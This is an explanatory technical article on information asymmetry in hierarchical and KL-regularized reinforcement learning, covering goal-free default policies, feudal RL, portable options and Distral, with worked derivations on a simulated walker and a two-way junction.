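# Information asymmetry between high-level and low-level controllers in hierarchical reinforcement learning

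## Two-level control and what is hidden from each part

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Hierarchical reinforcement learning splits the agent into levels. In the two-level form, a high-level controller selects what to do next and sends a command to a low-level controller, which turns the command into actions such as the torques at a robot's joints. Designers often withhold from one controller information that the other receives, which is called information asymmetry. For example, the low-level controller may receive no goal, task label or camera image, although the agent as a whole has all three.

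Researchers hide task information from the low-level controller in the hope of reusing that controller on other tasks. A module that learned to walk with no input about the destination might serve any task that involves walking. Researchers ran most of the direct tests of this idea between 2016 and 2023.

### A walker and its targets

In *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL* (2019), Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a simulated four-legged walker with eight actuators to reach a target on a flat floor. The walker earns reward only while it stands on the target. After it stays there for ten consecutive steps, the target reappears at another random spot. An episode lasts 25 seconds.

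The agent's policy assigns a probability to each possible action based on what the agent has observed. The walker has two kinds of observations. Proprioception covers its own body, such as joint angles and velocities, while task observations give the location of the target. The environment returns a number called the reward after each action, and learning adjusts the policy to increase the expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

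The reward in this task is sparse, meaning it is zero almost everywhere. A dense reward would give the walker a signal at every step, such as the negative of its distance to the target. Sparse rewards are easier to specify but harder to learn from, because an untrained policy moves the joints erratically and seldom reaches a target by chance.

How far one policy departs from another is usually measured by the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. To compute it, we take the ratio of each action's probability under the first policy to its probability under the second, then average the logarithm of this ratio over actions drawn from the first policy. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. Suppose the walker has just finished with one target and the next lies to its left. A policy that receives the target's location turns left with certainty, while a policy without it turns left or right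 with equal probability. The divergence of the first from the second is then log 2, or one bit (about 0.69 nats). On the straight stretch that follows, both policies move the legs in much the same way, so the divergence is close to zero.

### Two asymmetries under one name

In a two-level walker, the high-level controller receives all the observations, including the target's location, and outputs a command, written z, which is usually a vector of numbers. The low-level controller receives only z and proprioception, and sets the torques, so information about the target can reach the legs only through the command. In *Learning and Transfer of Modulated Locomotor Controllers* (Heess, Wayne and colleagues, 2016), the low-level controller also had no access to the body's absolute position.

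The other asymmetry needs no hierarchy. Galashov and colleagues gave their walker a single policy with access to all observations. They also trained a second network, the default policy, which received only proprioception in the main version of the experiment. The default policy learned by distillation, imitating the action probabilities of the agent's policy as closely as its inputs allowed. The agent's policy maximised reward minus a penalty proportional to its KL divergence from the default policy. During this training, the default policy serves only as the reference for the penalty and never moves the body. A designer can reuse it as the reference on a new task.

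Writers call both arrangements information asymmetry. In *Priors, Hierarchy, and Information Asymmetry for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Salter, Hartikainen and colleagues (2022) define the term as the masking of inputs across modules, which covers both. They draw one architecture in which every module has its own mask. This makes designs easier to compare, but the masks have quite different effects on the finished agent.

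Suppose the target jumps aside when the walker has almost reached it. In the two-level walker, the legs cannot respond until the high-level controller issues a new command, so the response comes late in designs where the command changes only every few steps. The undivided walker receives the target's location as input and can react at once. Its default policy affected only which behaviour training favoured. Success with one arrangement is therefore weak evidence for the other. For example, faster learning with a goal-free default policy does not establish that a goal-free low-level controller will work on new tasks.

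Tirumala, Noh and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Hierarchy for Learning and Transfer in KL-regularized RL*, gave both the agent's policy and the default policy an internal command, which divides each policy into an upper and a lower level. Tirumala, Galashov and colleagues (2020), in *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, mostly had the two policies share one low-level controller. For the walker, this shared controller receives proprioception and the command. The agent's high-level controller has access to the target's location when it chooses the command, while the default policy's upper level assigns probabilities to commands without that information. In some versions, that upper level receives only the previous command.

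| Module in the walker | Proprioception | Target location | Role of the command | Effect of its output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level controller | Yes | Yes | Produces it | Directs the low-level controller |
| Low-level controller | Yes | No | Receives it | Sets joint torques |
| Undivided policy | Yes | Yes | None | Sets joint torques |
| Default policy for the undivided policy | Yes | No | None | Reference during training |
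| Upper level of a two-level default policy | Optional | No | Gives probabilities for it | Reference during training |

### Why withhold a useful input

A network that receives the target's coordinates can learn a separate way of moving for each part of the floor, and nothing in training discourages this as long as reward comes in. Without the coordinates, the network has to respond to a given posture, under a given command, in the same way wherever the target is. Training can then improve it only through movements that increase reward across many targets. Such movements exist for a walker because which leg to lift next depends far more on the position of the other legs than on the destination.

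In 2020, Tirumala and colleagues gave a further reason to withhold an input from the default policy, which is to make it impossible for the default policy to copy the agent's policy exactly. If both policies had the same inputs, an exact copy would be the best the default policy could do. The penalty would then vanish, and the default policy would carry nothing general from one target to another.

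The same reasoning applies to information other than goals. Salter and colleagues mention a self-driving car whose default policy receives only what the car senses about itself, so what it learns does not depend on the car's location on the map. They also mention a robot arm that learns to grasp without receiving an object's shape or weight, so it has to find grasps that suit objects in general.

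Hiding information does not guarantee a useful skill. Tirumala and colleagues (2020) note that a default policy with no input about a box cannot represent how to push it, so a mask that suits walking may remove information that a manipulation task needs. If the command is rich enough, the high-level controller can also pass the target's coordinates through it, allowing the low-level controller to specialise to targets despite the mask. Designers therefore often restrict the command too, by keeping the vector small or penalising the information it carries.

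### Feudal reinforcement learning

The idea predates these walkers by more than two decades. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993) described an agent built as a chain of managers, each of which sets tasks for a sub-manager below it. Only the lowest level acts in the world. The sub-managers do not know at first what the commands mean, and learn this from which behaviour earns reward while each command is in force.

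Reward hiding is one of two separable principles that govern the chain of managers. A manager rewards its sub-manager for carrying out a command, whether or not the command was a good one. A sub-manager told to go south is rewarded for doing so even if the goal lies to the north, and it gets nothing if it disobeys and happens to reach the goal. The lower levels can therefore become competent early in training, before the agent has ever reached the top-level goal, which matters a great deal when rewards are sparse.

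Information is hidden in both directions. A sub-manager is not told the task that its manager was given from above. A manager is not told which choices the levels below made to satisfy its command, and its description of the world is only as detailed as its own choices require.

Dayan and Hinton tried the scheme on a maze. They divided the maze into large regions, each region into four smaller ones, and so on down to single squares, with a manager for every region. Managers at the middle levels could order a move north, south, east or west, or a search for the goal within the current region. Each manager used Q-learning, which learns an estimate of how good each action is in each situation, and treated the command from above as part of the situation. A level updated its estimates only when the levels below had done what it ordered.

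On a maze of 32 by 32 squares, the feudal agent was slower than ordinary Q-learning at the start because many of its early low-level moves carried out no command and were wasted. Later it learned to reach the goal much faster. The pattern was similar after the experimenters moved the goal. They had made little effort to tune the learning parameters and warned readers to interpret the curves with care. A more telling result for reuse is that the trained agent could execute large moves efficiently even where the route to the current goal did not need them, whereas the Q-learning agent had learned only about its one target.

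Dayan and Hinton acknowledged drawbacks to this design. A sub-manager with access to the task two levels up could sometimes do better by ignoring its manager, but giving every sub-manager that access would leave each with a search as large as the original problem. Each sub-manager also has to learn every task its manager might set, sensible or not, so the design makes most sense where tasks change. They thought the coarse view at the top was a more serious danger, because what happens next in the maze may depend on details that the high-level description omits, which can make the problem insoluble.

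Later two-level walkers use only part of this scheme. Their low-level controllers are not given the goal, as in downward information hiding. But the high-level controller usually receives all observations, including joint angles, so nothing is hidden upwards. The same task reward also trains both levels in the 2020 agents of Tirumala and colleagues. Without reward hiding, a low-level controller is not rewarded for obeying a command unless the walker reaches a target.

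### Portable options

The feudal maze agent could cope with a new goal, but each of its managers was tied to a particular region of a particular maze. In a different maze, the managers' estimates would refer to places that don't exist there. Konidaris and Barto worked on this problem in 2007 using options, which are skills that each consist of a policy and conditions for starting and stopping it. An agent usually learns an option in terms of the current problem's state description, so the option is useless in a similar problem with a different description.

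As a remedy, *Building Portable Options*, by Konidaris and Barto, proposes learning options in agent-space, the space spanned by features that are present in every problem of a series and keep the same meaning throughout. The description specific to one problem is its problem-space. The angle of the walker's knee is an agent-space feature because it means the same thing on any floor. The point three metres from the origin, however, may be open ground in one room and a wall in the next, so floor coordinates belong to problem-space.

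A module may have to do without an input because the next task lacks that input or gives it another meaning. This reason is separate from the concern that the module will specialise to a goal, and the two can apply to different signals. For example, absolute position does not reveal the current target, but a low-level controller that depends on it may fail in a new arena.

Agent-space features often contain too little information to solve a whole task. A walker cannot reach a target using joint angles alone, so some part of the agent must still use the problem-space description. Konidaris and Barto's experiments fit this division of labour, since portable options performed best when combined with options learned in problem-space. In 2012, Konidaris, Scheidwasser and Barto applied shared features to reward. Over a sequence of tasks, their agent learned a portable shaping function, which provides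 an additional signal to guide learning on later tasks.

### Helpers that receive more than the policy

Robot learning also widely uses the opposite asymmetry. Many training methods include a critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from a situation. The critic is needed only during training, so a designer using a simulator can give it information that the deployed policy will never have, such as the exact friction of the floor. A teacher policy can receive the same information, while a student policy learns to imitate it using ordinary sensors.

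When a policy lacks information because its sensors are limited, the aim is to get the best possible behaviour from those sensors. A deployed policy, for example, does not receive the floor's friction because a real robot cannot readily measure it, but the designer would provide it if possible. The designer of a goal-free default policy or low-level controller instead withholds an available input to make it more general.

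In a comparison close to the teacher case, Galashov and colleagues replaced the restricted default policy on the moving-target task with a pretrained expert that had access to the full state. Learning sped up significantly. But the expert could already solve that task, and the researchers judged the method useful mainly for shortening the experiment cycle.

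## What a default policy learns when it cannot see the goal

A default policy that cannot see the goal can only predict what the agent tends to do in a given situation. The default policy and the agent's policy share a single training objective. Solving it shows what the default learns to predict and how those predictions change the agent's behaviour.

### The objective

Galashov and colleagues split everything the agent has observed and done so far into two parts. The goal information, g, goes only to the agent's policy π. The shared information, h, goes to both π and the default policy π₀. For the walker in the main version of their experiment, g is the target's location and h is proprioception. Training maximises the KL-regularized objective:

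L = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( rₜ − α KL( π(·|g,h) ‖ π₀(·|h) ) ) ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. E is the average over the trajectories that the agent's policy produces. The weight α sets the size of the divergence penalty relative to reward. With α = 0.5, one nat of divergence lowers the objective as much as losing half a unit of reward.

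The split between g and h can take many forms. If h is empty, the default has the same action probabilities in every situation. h could also contain only the agent's past actions. When an agent learns several tasks, g can be the label of the current task and h everything else. If the designer fixes the default as a uniform distribution instead of training it, the objective reduces to entropy regularization, a common method that rewards the agent for varying its actions.

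In a simple one-step task, an agent at a junction turns left or right. The goal information specifies whether the goal is on the left or right. The correct turn earns a reward of 1, the wrong turn earns 0, and the episode ends. The default policy receives the same input in every episode.

### The best policy and the best default

Suppose first that the default stays fixed. Write Q(a) for the value of an action, meaning the reward the agent can expect after taking it, minus the penalties it will pay at later steps. In each situation the agent's policy has to maximise

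Σₐ π(a) [ Q(a) − α log( π(a) / π₀(a) ) ].

With Z = Σₐ π₀(a) exp(Q(a)/α), this expression equals α log Z minus α times the KL divergence of π from the distribution π₀(a) exp(Q(a)/α) / Z. The first term does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore

π(a|g,h) = π₀(a|h) exp(Q(a)/α) / Z.

The agent reweights the default's action probabilities by exponentiated value. Tirumala and colleagues gave this result in 2020 for α = 1. At the junction, with α = 0.5, the odds of the correct turn over the wrong one rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If the default turns each way half the time, the agent turns correctly 88% of the time. Because the formula multiplies the default's probabilities, the agent never takes an action to which the default assigns zero probability, however valuable.

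Now suppose the agent's policy stays fixed and the default adapts. The default enters the objective only through the penalty, and it lowers the penalty by assigning high probability to the actions that the agent takes. It has to do so with one distribution for all the goals that are compatible with h. The quantity to maximise is

Σ_g p(g|h) Σₐ π(a|g,h) log π₀(a|h).

An average log probability of this kind is highest when the predicted probabilities match the actual frequencies. The best default is therefore

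π₀(a|h) = Σ_g p(g|h) π(a|g,h),

the average of the goal-specific policies, weighted by how probable each goal is given what the default receives. In longer episodes, the version that Galashov and colleagues derived pools all the moments at which h is the same and gives later moments less weight, in line with the discount.

If both goals are equally likely and the agent turns correctly 90% of the time, the best default turns each way half the time. The penalty for either goal is then 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5), or 0.53 bits. In a corridor where both goals require the same action, the goal-specific policies are identical, so the default, which is their average, matches them and the penalty is zero. The agent is therefore penalised only where its behaviour depends on the goal.

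A neural network may be unable to represent this average. The default policy for a walker usually outputs a Gaussian distribution over joint torques, which has a single peak. If one goal requires a steering signal of −1 and the other requires +1, the best Gaussian is centred at 0, which suits neither goal, and is wide enough to cover both signals. Tirumala and colleagues warned that a Gaussian default may model the mixture poorly for this reason.

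### Copying the policy and inferring the goal

If h contains the goal, the average has a single term, and the best default is a copy of the agent's policy. During training the copy lags behind the agent's policy, so the penalty still discourages rapid change, as in methods that keep a policy close to an older version of itself.

A default policy can still receive information about the goal when the goal is left out of h. The weights p(g|h) depend on everything the default receives, and past actions can be strong evidence. Suppose the agent makes two turns towards the same goal, each correct 90% of the time, and both goals are equally likely at the start. After a left turn, the probability of the left goal is 0.9. A default with access to that turn predicts another left turn with probability 0.82, which is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1. The average penalty is then 0.21 bits for the second turn, down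 from 0.53 bits for the first. A default without memory predicts 50/50 both times, so the penalty stays at 0.53 bits.

This leakage changes what the default does when it controls the body on its own. Tirumala and colleagues pointed out that the best default with access to the full history generates the same trajectories as an agent that picks a task at random and carries it out. It commits to one goal after its first few actions, whereas a default without memory can turn left at one junction and right at the next, and make no progress. This persistence may help exploration, but a default that infers the goal also learns something closer to a set of complete routes than to a general way of moving.

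A designer who wants to hide the goal therefore has to consider what the remaining inputs reveal. Joint velocities can give the same evidence about the goal as past actions, since a body already leaning into a left turn probably has a target on its left.

### The penalty as a limit on goal information

The conditional mutual information between the agent's action and the goal, given h, measures how much the action reveals about the goal to an observer who already knows h. Galashov and colleagues showed that the average KL penalty is at least this large.

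The proof introduces the agent's average policy, π̄(a|h) = Σ_g p(g|h) π(a|g,h), as a middle term:

E[ log π(a|g,h)/π₀(a|h) ] = E[ log π(a|g,h)/π̄(a|h) ] + E[ log π̄(a|h)/π₀(a|h) ].

The left side is the average penalty. The first term on the right is the conditional mutual information between goal and action. The last term is the average KL divergence of π̄ from the default, so it cannot be negative. The average penalty is therefore an upper bound on the goal information in the action, and the two are equal when the default is π̄, the best default.

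At the junction with equally likely goals, the entire 0.53-bit average penalty is information about the goal. If the default instead turned left 80% of the time, the average penalty would rise to 0.85 bits. The action would carry no more information about the goal than before, and the additional 0.32 bits would come from the default predicting the action less well.

Maximising the KL-regularized objective therefore maximises a lower bound on a second objective, which subtracts α for each nat of goal information the agent uses. Methods that limit how much information passes from an input to an output are called information bottleneck methods. This interpretation explains why the agent tends towards behaviour that works without the goal. However, the bound applies separately at each step and takes h as given, so the total penalty for pursuing a goal depends on the default's memory. In the two-turn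 example, a default with memory gives a smaller penalty for the second turn because the first has already revealed most of the goal.

### Rare goals

So far both goals were equally likely. Suppose now that the left goal occurs in 80% of episodes, and that the two policies adapt to each other until neither can improve the objective. Let q be the probability that the default turns left, and let k = exp(1/α) be the factor by which the correct turn gains weight. Putting the agent's best policy into the objective leaves α times

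0.8 log( 1 + q(k − 1) ) + 0.2 log( k − q(k − 1) ).

This expression is highest at q = (0.8(k + 1) − 1)/(k − 1), or at q = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With α = 0.5, the best default turns left about 89% of the time. When the goal is on the right, the agent then turns right only about 47% of the time, so it fails more often than it succeeds. With α = 1, the default and the agent both always turn left.

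| Left goal 80% likely | Default turns left | Agent correct, left goal | Agent correct, right goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1, learned default | 80% | over 99% | over 99% |
| α = 0.5, default fixed at 50/50 | 50% | 88% | 88% |
| α = 0.5, learned default | 89% | 98% | 47% |
| α = 1, learned default | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The agent has the goal information in every row, so it could turn correctly each time. With α = 0.5 and the learned default, turning right with certainty would incur a divergence of 2.24 nats and therefore a penalty of 1.12, which exceeds the reward of 1. Even if the default adapted to an agent that was always correct, that agent would receive a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.25, for a score of 0.75. An agent that ignored the goal and always turned left would score 0.80. The jointly best pair of policies scores 0.81. Once α exceeds about 0.72, the agent in the best pair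 never pursues the rare goal.

The same pressure also produces the method's benefits. Tirumala and colleagues expected that an agent that relies less on g might be more robust and might generalize better to goals it had not met in training. The pressure helps the agent reach a rare goal when the usual behaviour still works, as with a target at the end of the usual corridor, but hinders it when the goal requires different behaviour, such as an unusual turn.

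The penalty's effect depends on the size of the reward relative to α. Galashov and colleagues used α = 0.01 as the standard setting in their continuous-control experiments, where the reward for reaching a target ranged from 1 per step to 60. At the junction, a weight that small would leave even a one-in-a-million goal unaffected. The tasks in their experiments are less clear-cut, because the walker can incur a penalty at every step while the reward comes late or never. Until the agent has found some reward for a goal, the penalty is its only learning signal, and its best policy is to follow the default.

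### Training both policies together

The two halves of the solution suggest an alternating procedure, in which the agent's policy improves against the current default and the default then moves to the new average. At the junction, with α = 0.5 and the left goal 80% likely, an agent that starts from a 50/50 default learns to go right 88% of the time when the goal is on the right. The default then shifts to 73% left, which lowers the agent's success rate on this rarer goal to 73%. The rate falls to 63% after another round and approaches 47% with further rounds.

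Statisticians use a similar alternation to fit models with hidden variables. Variational expectation maximization deals with data x that a hidden cause z has produced. The probability of the data is hard to compute, so the method maximises a lower bound on its logarithm:

log p(x) ≥ E_q[ log p(x|z) − log( q(z|x) / p(z) ) ].

The prior p(z) is a guess about the hidden cause z before seeing the data x, and q(z|x) is the guess after seeing them. In reinforcement learning, the task corresponds to the data, a whole trajectory to the hidden cause, and the total reward divided by α to log p(x|z). The agent's policy is like q because it generates trajectories given the task, and the default policy is like the prior because it generates them without access to the task.

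If the environment's dynamics are the same for every task, the transition probabilities in q and p cancel. Only the ratio of action probabilities remains, and the average of its logarithm at each step is the KL penalty. The same asymmetry is familiar from statistics, where the prior never has access to the individual data point. Here, however, the likelihood is not learned, because the reward function is fixed.

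Earlier policy-search methods based on expectation maximization repeatedly replaced the default with the latest policy. The penalty then limited the size of each change but did not constrain the final result. A default with restricted inputs can never fully match the policy, so the penalty persists. With equally likely goals and α = 0.5, the agent at the junction still makes the wrong turn 12% of the time after training.

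Nobody can compute p(g|h) for a walker, so training neural networks requires an approximation. The agent acts and stores short stretches of experience, and three networks learn from samples of it. The critic learns to predict future reward minus future penalties. The agent's policy learns to favor actions with high predicted value while keeping its divergence from the default low. The default learns to reduce the same divergence by matching the agent's policy, which is a form of distillation.

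If most stored experience with a given posture comes from one goal, sampling automatically gives that goal the most weight in what the default policy learns for that posture. To keep learning stable, Tirumala and colleagues trained the current default policy by distillation but computed the agent's penalty with a slowly updated copy.

### Distral, the multitask origin

Galashov and colleagues built on Distral (Teh, Bapst and colleagues, 2017), an algorithm for learning several tasks at once. Distral, short for "distill and transfer learning", gave each task its own policy and trained one shared policy to be their average. The shared policy served as the default for every task and did not receive the task's label, so the label was the hidden goal information. Distral linked the tasks through behaviour, whereas earlier multitask agents had shared network parameters, and learning on one task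 often interfered with learning on another.

Teh and colleagues identified a danger related to that of rare goals. If the agent solves an easy task before it finds any reward in the others, the shared policy learns the solution to that task and pulls the other tasks' policies towards it. All of them may then converge on that solution and stop exploring before they find reward elsewhere. A hard task can therefore go unsolved even if it is as common as the others.

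Their remedy was an entropy term, which pays each task policy for varied actions. If c₁ is the weight on the KL penalty and c₂ the weight on entropy, the best policy for a task becomes proportional to

π₀(a|h)^ρ exp( Q(a)/(c₁ + c₂) ), with ρ = c₁/(c₁ + c₂).

Raising the default policy to a power below one flattens it. With equal weights, the power ρ is one half, so if the default turns left 99% of the time, an agent with no information about value turns left only 91% of the time. The designer can thus adjust the amount of exploration separately from the amount of sharing.

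In a small grid world used to test Distral, a corridor connects two rooms, and each task places the goal at a different random location. The agent observes its position, previous action and previous reward. In the middle of the corridor, the shared policy cannot infer from position alone which room the agent is heading for, but it can from the previous action. The trained shared policy kept the agent moving in the same direction. This leakage through history is useful here because it carries an agent with an unknown goal all the way to the other room. The Distral agent learned significantly faster than one that learned a separate policy for each task.

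Teh and colleagues then compared Distral with versions of A3C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on three sets of tasks in a first-person 3D environment. On eight mazes, every version of Distral learned faster and reached better final scores than the three A3C baselines. Versions of Distral without the entropy term learned faster at first but had lower final scores than those with it, which the researchers attributed to insufficient exploration late in training. Distral also had better final results on four navigation tasks with changing maps.

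The eight laser-tag tasks differed much more from one another, and some required skills such as jumping. Distral clearly outperformed a single A3C policy trained on all eight, but was not significantly better than the best baseline, A3C trained separately on each task. This is consistent with the theory that an average of policies is informative only where the policies agree. The experiments do not isolate the effect of hiding the task label, because no version gave it to the shared policy. They support learning a common default, but not the stronger claim that the default must lack the goal.

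### When a default speeds up learning

The formulas above describe the best policies but not how quickly an agent finds them. Moskovitz, Arbel and colleagues (2021) proved results about speed for a simplified case in *Towards an Understanding of Default Policies in Multitask Policy Optimization*. Their agent has finitely many states and actions, stores a separate set of action probabilities for every state, and can compute exactly how each change affects the objective. They measured the quality of a default by its total variation distance d from the optimal policy, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities. If the optimal policy always takes one particular action in a state, d is the probability that the default takes another.

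The baseline for comparison is a uniform default policy, which takes a wrong action with probability 1 − 1/|A| when there are |A| actions. A learned default has a better guarantee than the uniform one if it is closer to the optimal policy. At a junction with two turns, this means it has to choose the correct turn more than half the time.

The size of the improvement depends on a coefficient:

κ = 2|A|(1 − d) / ( 2|A|(1 − d) − 1 ).

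For a given penalty weight, the bound on the agent's final error is proportional to κ, and the number of updates that guarantees a chosen accuracy is proportional to κ². A uniform default has κ = 2, and a perfect default has a κ slightly above 1 if there are many actions. Even a perfect default therefore only cuts the error bound to about half and the guaranteed number of updates to about a quarter. Moskovitz and colleagues called the gains over a uniform default relatively small. They also derived a bound for an agent that starts training as a copy of the default. The number of updates in that bound is proportional to d, so a nearly correct default can save many more updates.

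For a family of tasks, the condition is that the average distance between the default and the optimal policies stays below 1 − 1/|A|. A default can meet this condition and still fail on one goal. If the left goal is 80% likely, a default that always turns left is wrong 20% of the time, well below the limit of 50% with two actions. But it is always wrong when the goal is on the right, so the bound gives no guarantee for that goal.

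A default that always turns left minimises the average total variation distance in this example. Moskovitz and colleagues proved that, for optimal policies that each take a single action, the minimum lies at the most common action. An appendix to their paper claims the same for KL divergence, but this conflicts with the average derived earlier and holds only when all tasks share the same optimal action. The appendix correctly reduces the KL loss to the average of −log π₀ over the optimal actions. If any task requires a right turn, this loss is infinite for a default that always turns left, whereas an 80/20 default keeps it at 0.50 nats.

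The proofs use the KL divergence of the default from the agent's policy, which reverses the direction used in the objective above. The two directions can lead to quite different solutions. Galashov and colleagues tried both on the moving-target task and found no significant difference. This suggests that the direction matters little for that task, but it does not extend the proofs to neural networks. The theory also takes the default's inputs as given, so it implies that tasks must share optimal actions in some states but does not indicate which inputs a designer should hide to expose this agreement.

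Moskovitz and colleagues tested their ideas on a tree in which the agent chooses left or right at each fork. The route to the reward began with the same four choices in every task, and only the rest of it varied. Their algorithm counted how often each action was the most probable one under the policies it had trained on previous tasks, and made actions with higher counts more probable in the default policy. In runs of five tasks, repeated with 20 random seeds, it solved the tasks more consistently than methods that distilled the default policy continuously.

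The distilled defaults favored one turn much less strongly at the first fork, although every task required the same turn there. Continuous distillation trains the default on the agent's early behavior, which is far from optimal and varies from run to run. When Moskovitz and colleagues started distillation later within each task, the average reward rose, but it dropped slightly when too little time remained to train the default. They recommended distilling only once the agent performs well. Early distillation is not always harmful, however, since Galashov and colleagues had trained both policies from the start and reported large gains in learning speed. A walker's default may learn something useful, such as how to stay upright, before the agent can reliably reach a target.

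## How the penalty works across two levels of control

In the steering example, the best Gaussian default was centred on 0, although the correct action was always −1 or +1. In a similar example from Tirumala and colleagues (2020), a light that the default cannot observe determines whether the agent should go left (−1) or right (+1).

Suppose the light is on half the time and the agent's actions scatter around the correct value with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best Gaussian default has a standard deviation of about 1, and only 19% of its samples land within 0.2 of a correct value. The agent's penalty is 2.31 nats per step. A default with one narrow peak at −1 and another at +1 would reduce it to 0.69 nats, or one bit, which is the information in the state of the light. The other 1.6 nats arise because a Gaussian has only one peak.

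Tirumala and colleagues found something similar in a simulated task where a four-legged walker pushes a box to a target. They held the default's inputs fixed and varied the goal. The distribution of the agent's actions had several peaks, and the Gaussian default spread its probability across all of them. The agent's average divergence was 11.35 from the Gaussian default and 2.64 from a default with two levels. The agents trained with each default also differed, so the default's shape may not explain the whole gap. Their 2019 and 2020 papers also report the same two figures for different versions of the task.

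### A command as a hidden choice

A two-level default first draws a command z and then draws an action that depends on z. Suppose its low-level controller outputs roughly −1 for a negative command and +1 for a positive one. If the default draws z from N(0, 1), the Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it goes left half the time and right half the time, and almost never chooses an action near 0. In general, its action probabilities are

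π₀(a|h) = ∫ π₀ᴴ(z|h) π₀ᴸ(a|z,h) dz,

where the superscripts H and L mark the high and low levels and h is the shared information, as before. Each command gives a single Gaussian over actions, but the average over all commands can have many peaks.

A default policy that fits past behaviour more closely can be less useful on a new task. In a small test with two-dimensional actions, Tirumala and colleagues trained agents on four tasks whose rewards were concentrated around different points. A default made of several Gaussians matched the four solutions almost perfectly. But when they allowed ten training iterations on a fifth task, whose best action lay elsewhere, a single broad Gaussian was the better default because it covered more of the actions that no earlier task had required.

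### Splitting the divergence

The agent's policy has the same two-level form, with the goal information g available only at the top:

π(a,z|g,h) = πᴴ(z|g,h) πᴸ(a|z,h).

The penalty for a single-level policy compares the probabilities of actions. For a two-level policy, computing the probability of one action means averaging over every command that could have produced it. With continuous commands, this average usually has no exact formula. In 2019, Tirumala and colleagues therefore replaced the divergence with an upper bound that is easy to compute. The bound requires commands to have the same dimension and the same meaning in both policies.

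The proof considers the divergence between the joint distributions of action and command, KL(a,z), which splits in two ways. Taking the action first gives

KL(a,z) = KL(a) + E[ KL( π(z|a,g,h) ‖ π₀(z|a,h) ) ].

Here KL(a) is the original divergence between action probabilities. The last term compares the commands that the two policies are likely to have used, given that they produced the same action. It cannot be negative, so KL(a) is at most KL(a,z). Taking the command first gives

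KL(a,z) = KL( πᴴ(z|g,h) ‖ π₀ᴴ(z|h) ) + E[ KL( πᴸ(a|z,h) ‖ π₀ᴸ(a|z,h) ) ].

The original divergence is therefore no larger than the sum of a divergence between commands and a divergence between actions given the command. Both divergences are between Gaussians, so each has an exact formula, and the average over commands needs only a few samples. Subtracting the sum from the reward gives a lower bound on the original objective, and training maximises this bound.

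The overstatement can affect behaviour. If two commands lead to the same action, the original penalty is the same for both, but the bound favours the command that is more probable under the default.

When the agent and the default share one low-level controller, the divergence between actions given the command is zero. The objective becomes

E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( rₜ − α KL( πᴴ(z|g,h) ‖ π₀ᴴ(z|h) ) ) ].

The penalty now applies only to commands. An unusual joint movement does not increase the penalty if the command that produces it is likely under the default policy.

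### The price of a command

For a command with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence from N(0, 1) is

½( μ² + σ² − 1 ) − log σ.

Suppose the high-level controller draws its command from N(1, 0.5²) when the light is on. The divergence is 0.125 + 0.693, or about 0.82 nats (1.18 bits). The command is positive 98% of the time, so the agent nearly always goes right. Drawing the command from N(−1, 0.5²) when the light is off gives the same divergence.

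| Distribution of the command | Penalty in nats | Penalty in bits | Chance that z is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| N(1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.72 | 84% |
| N(1, 0.5²) | 0.82 | 1.18 | 98% |
| N(1, 0.1²) | 2.31 | 3.33 | over 99.9% |
| N(2, 0.5²) | 2.32 | 3.34 | over 99.9% |

Moving the command further from 0 or making it more precise nearly triples the penalty but hardly changes the action, since this low-level controller responds only to the sign. Greater precision is worthwhile only if the low-level controller responds to finer differences and those differences increase reward. For a vector with independent components, the divergences add up, so ten components distributed as N(1, 0.5²) have a total divergence of 8.2 nats.

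The weight α converts this divergence into lost reward. In 2020, Tirumala and colleagues tried weights from 0.0001 to 0.1 when tuning their agents on a task with a reward of 60 for reaching a target. Sending the 0.82-nat command at every step of the longest possible episode, 400 steps, would reduce the total reward by 0.03 at the lowest weight and 33 at the highest, before discounting. Depending on α, the same architecture can therefore penalize communication between its levels very little or heavily.

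### Why the goal mask needs a penalty

A mask on the low-level controller achieves little if the high-level controller can send the target's coordinates through z without penalty. The penalty discourages this. If the low-level controller and the default lack the goal, the action depends on the goal only through the command. The action therefore carries no more information about the goal than the command does, and the average penalty on commands is at least as large as the information the command carries. In the light example, the action carries 0.84 bits about whether the light is on, the command carries 0.91 bits, and the penalty is 1.18 bits. The small loss between command and action occurs because the low-level controller uses only the command's sign. The penalty exceeds the information in the command because the commands for the two states of the light, taken together, do not follow N(0,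 1) exactly.

Tirumala and colleagues described the high-level controller as being penalized for every bit it sends. When a target is equally likely to be in any of 64 squares, a command that identifies the square incurs a penalty of at least 6 bits on average if the default has no access to earlier commands. A command that selects one of eight headings can incur a penalty of as little as 3 bits. If the heading is enough to reach the target, sending the coordinates would increase the penalty without increasing the reward. The low-level controller then has to handle balance and leg coordination from its own inputs, because including those details in the command would also increase the penalty.

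The penalty on commands also depends on the mask that hides the target's location from the shared low-level controller. If the low-level controller received that location, it could solve the task alone while the high-level controller sent random commands from N(0, 1) and incurred no penalty. The low-level controller could then specialise to each target, just as an undivided policy can.

The penalty limits information and also keeps the agent's commands in the region the default draws from. Randomly drawn commands are then more likely to produce movements the agent has practised, which helps a new high-level controller explore.

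### Inputs for the four modules

With separate low-level controllers, a designer can choose which inputs each of four modules receives. In the 2019 experiments, this choice depended on which level was to be reused.

| Module | Low-level controller reused on a new task | High-level controller reused in a new body |
|---|---|---|
| High-level controller | All observations | Task observations only |
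| Low-level controller | Proprioception, sometimes with box or target positions | Proprioception only |
| High-level default | Previous command or nothing | Previous command or nothing |
| Low-level default | Same as the low-level controller | Shared with the low-level controller |

The high-level default can also receive more than the previous command. In a 2020 task where the agent visited several targets in sequence, the default received the positions of all the targets but not which one came next. Salter and colleagues say that withholding the task label from this module encourages the reuse of high-level behaviour across tasks.

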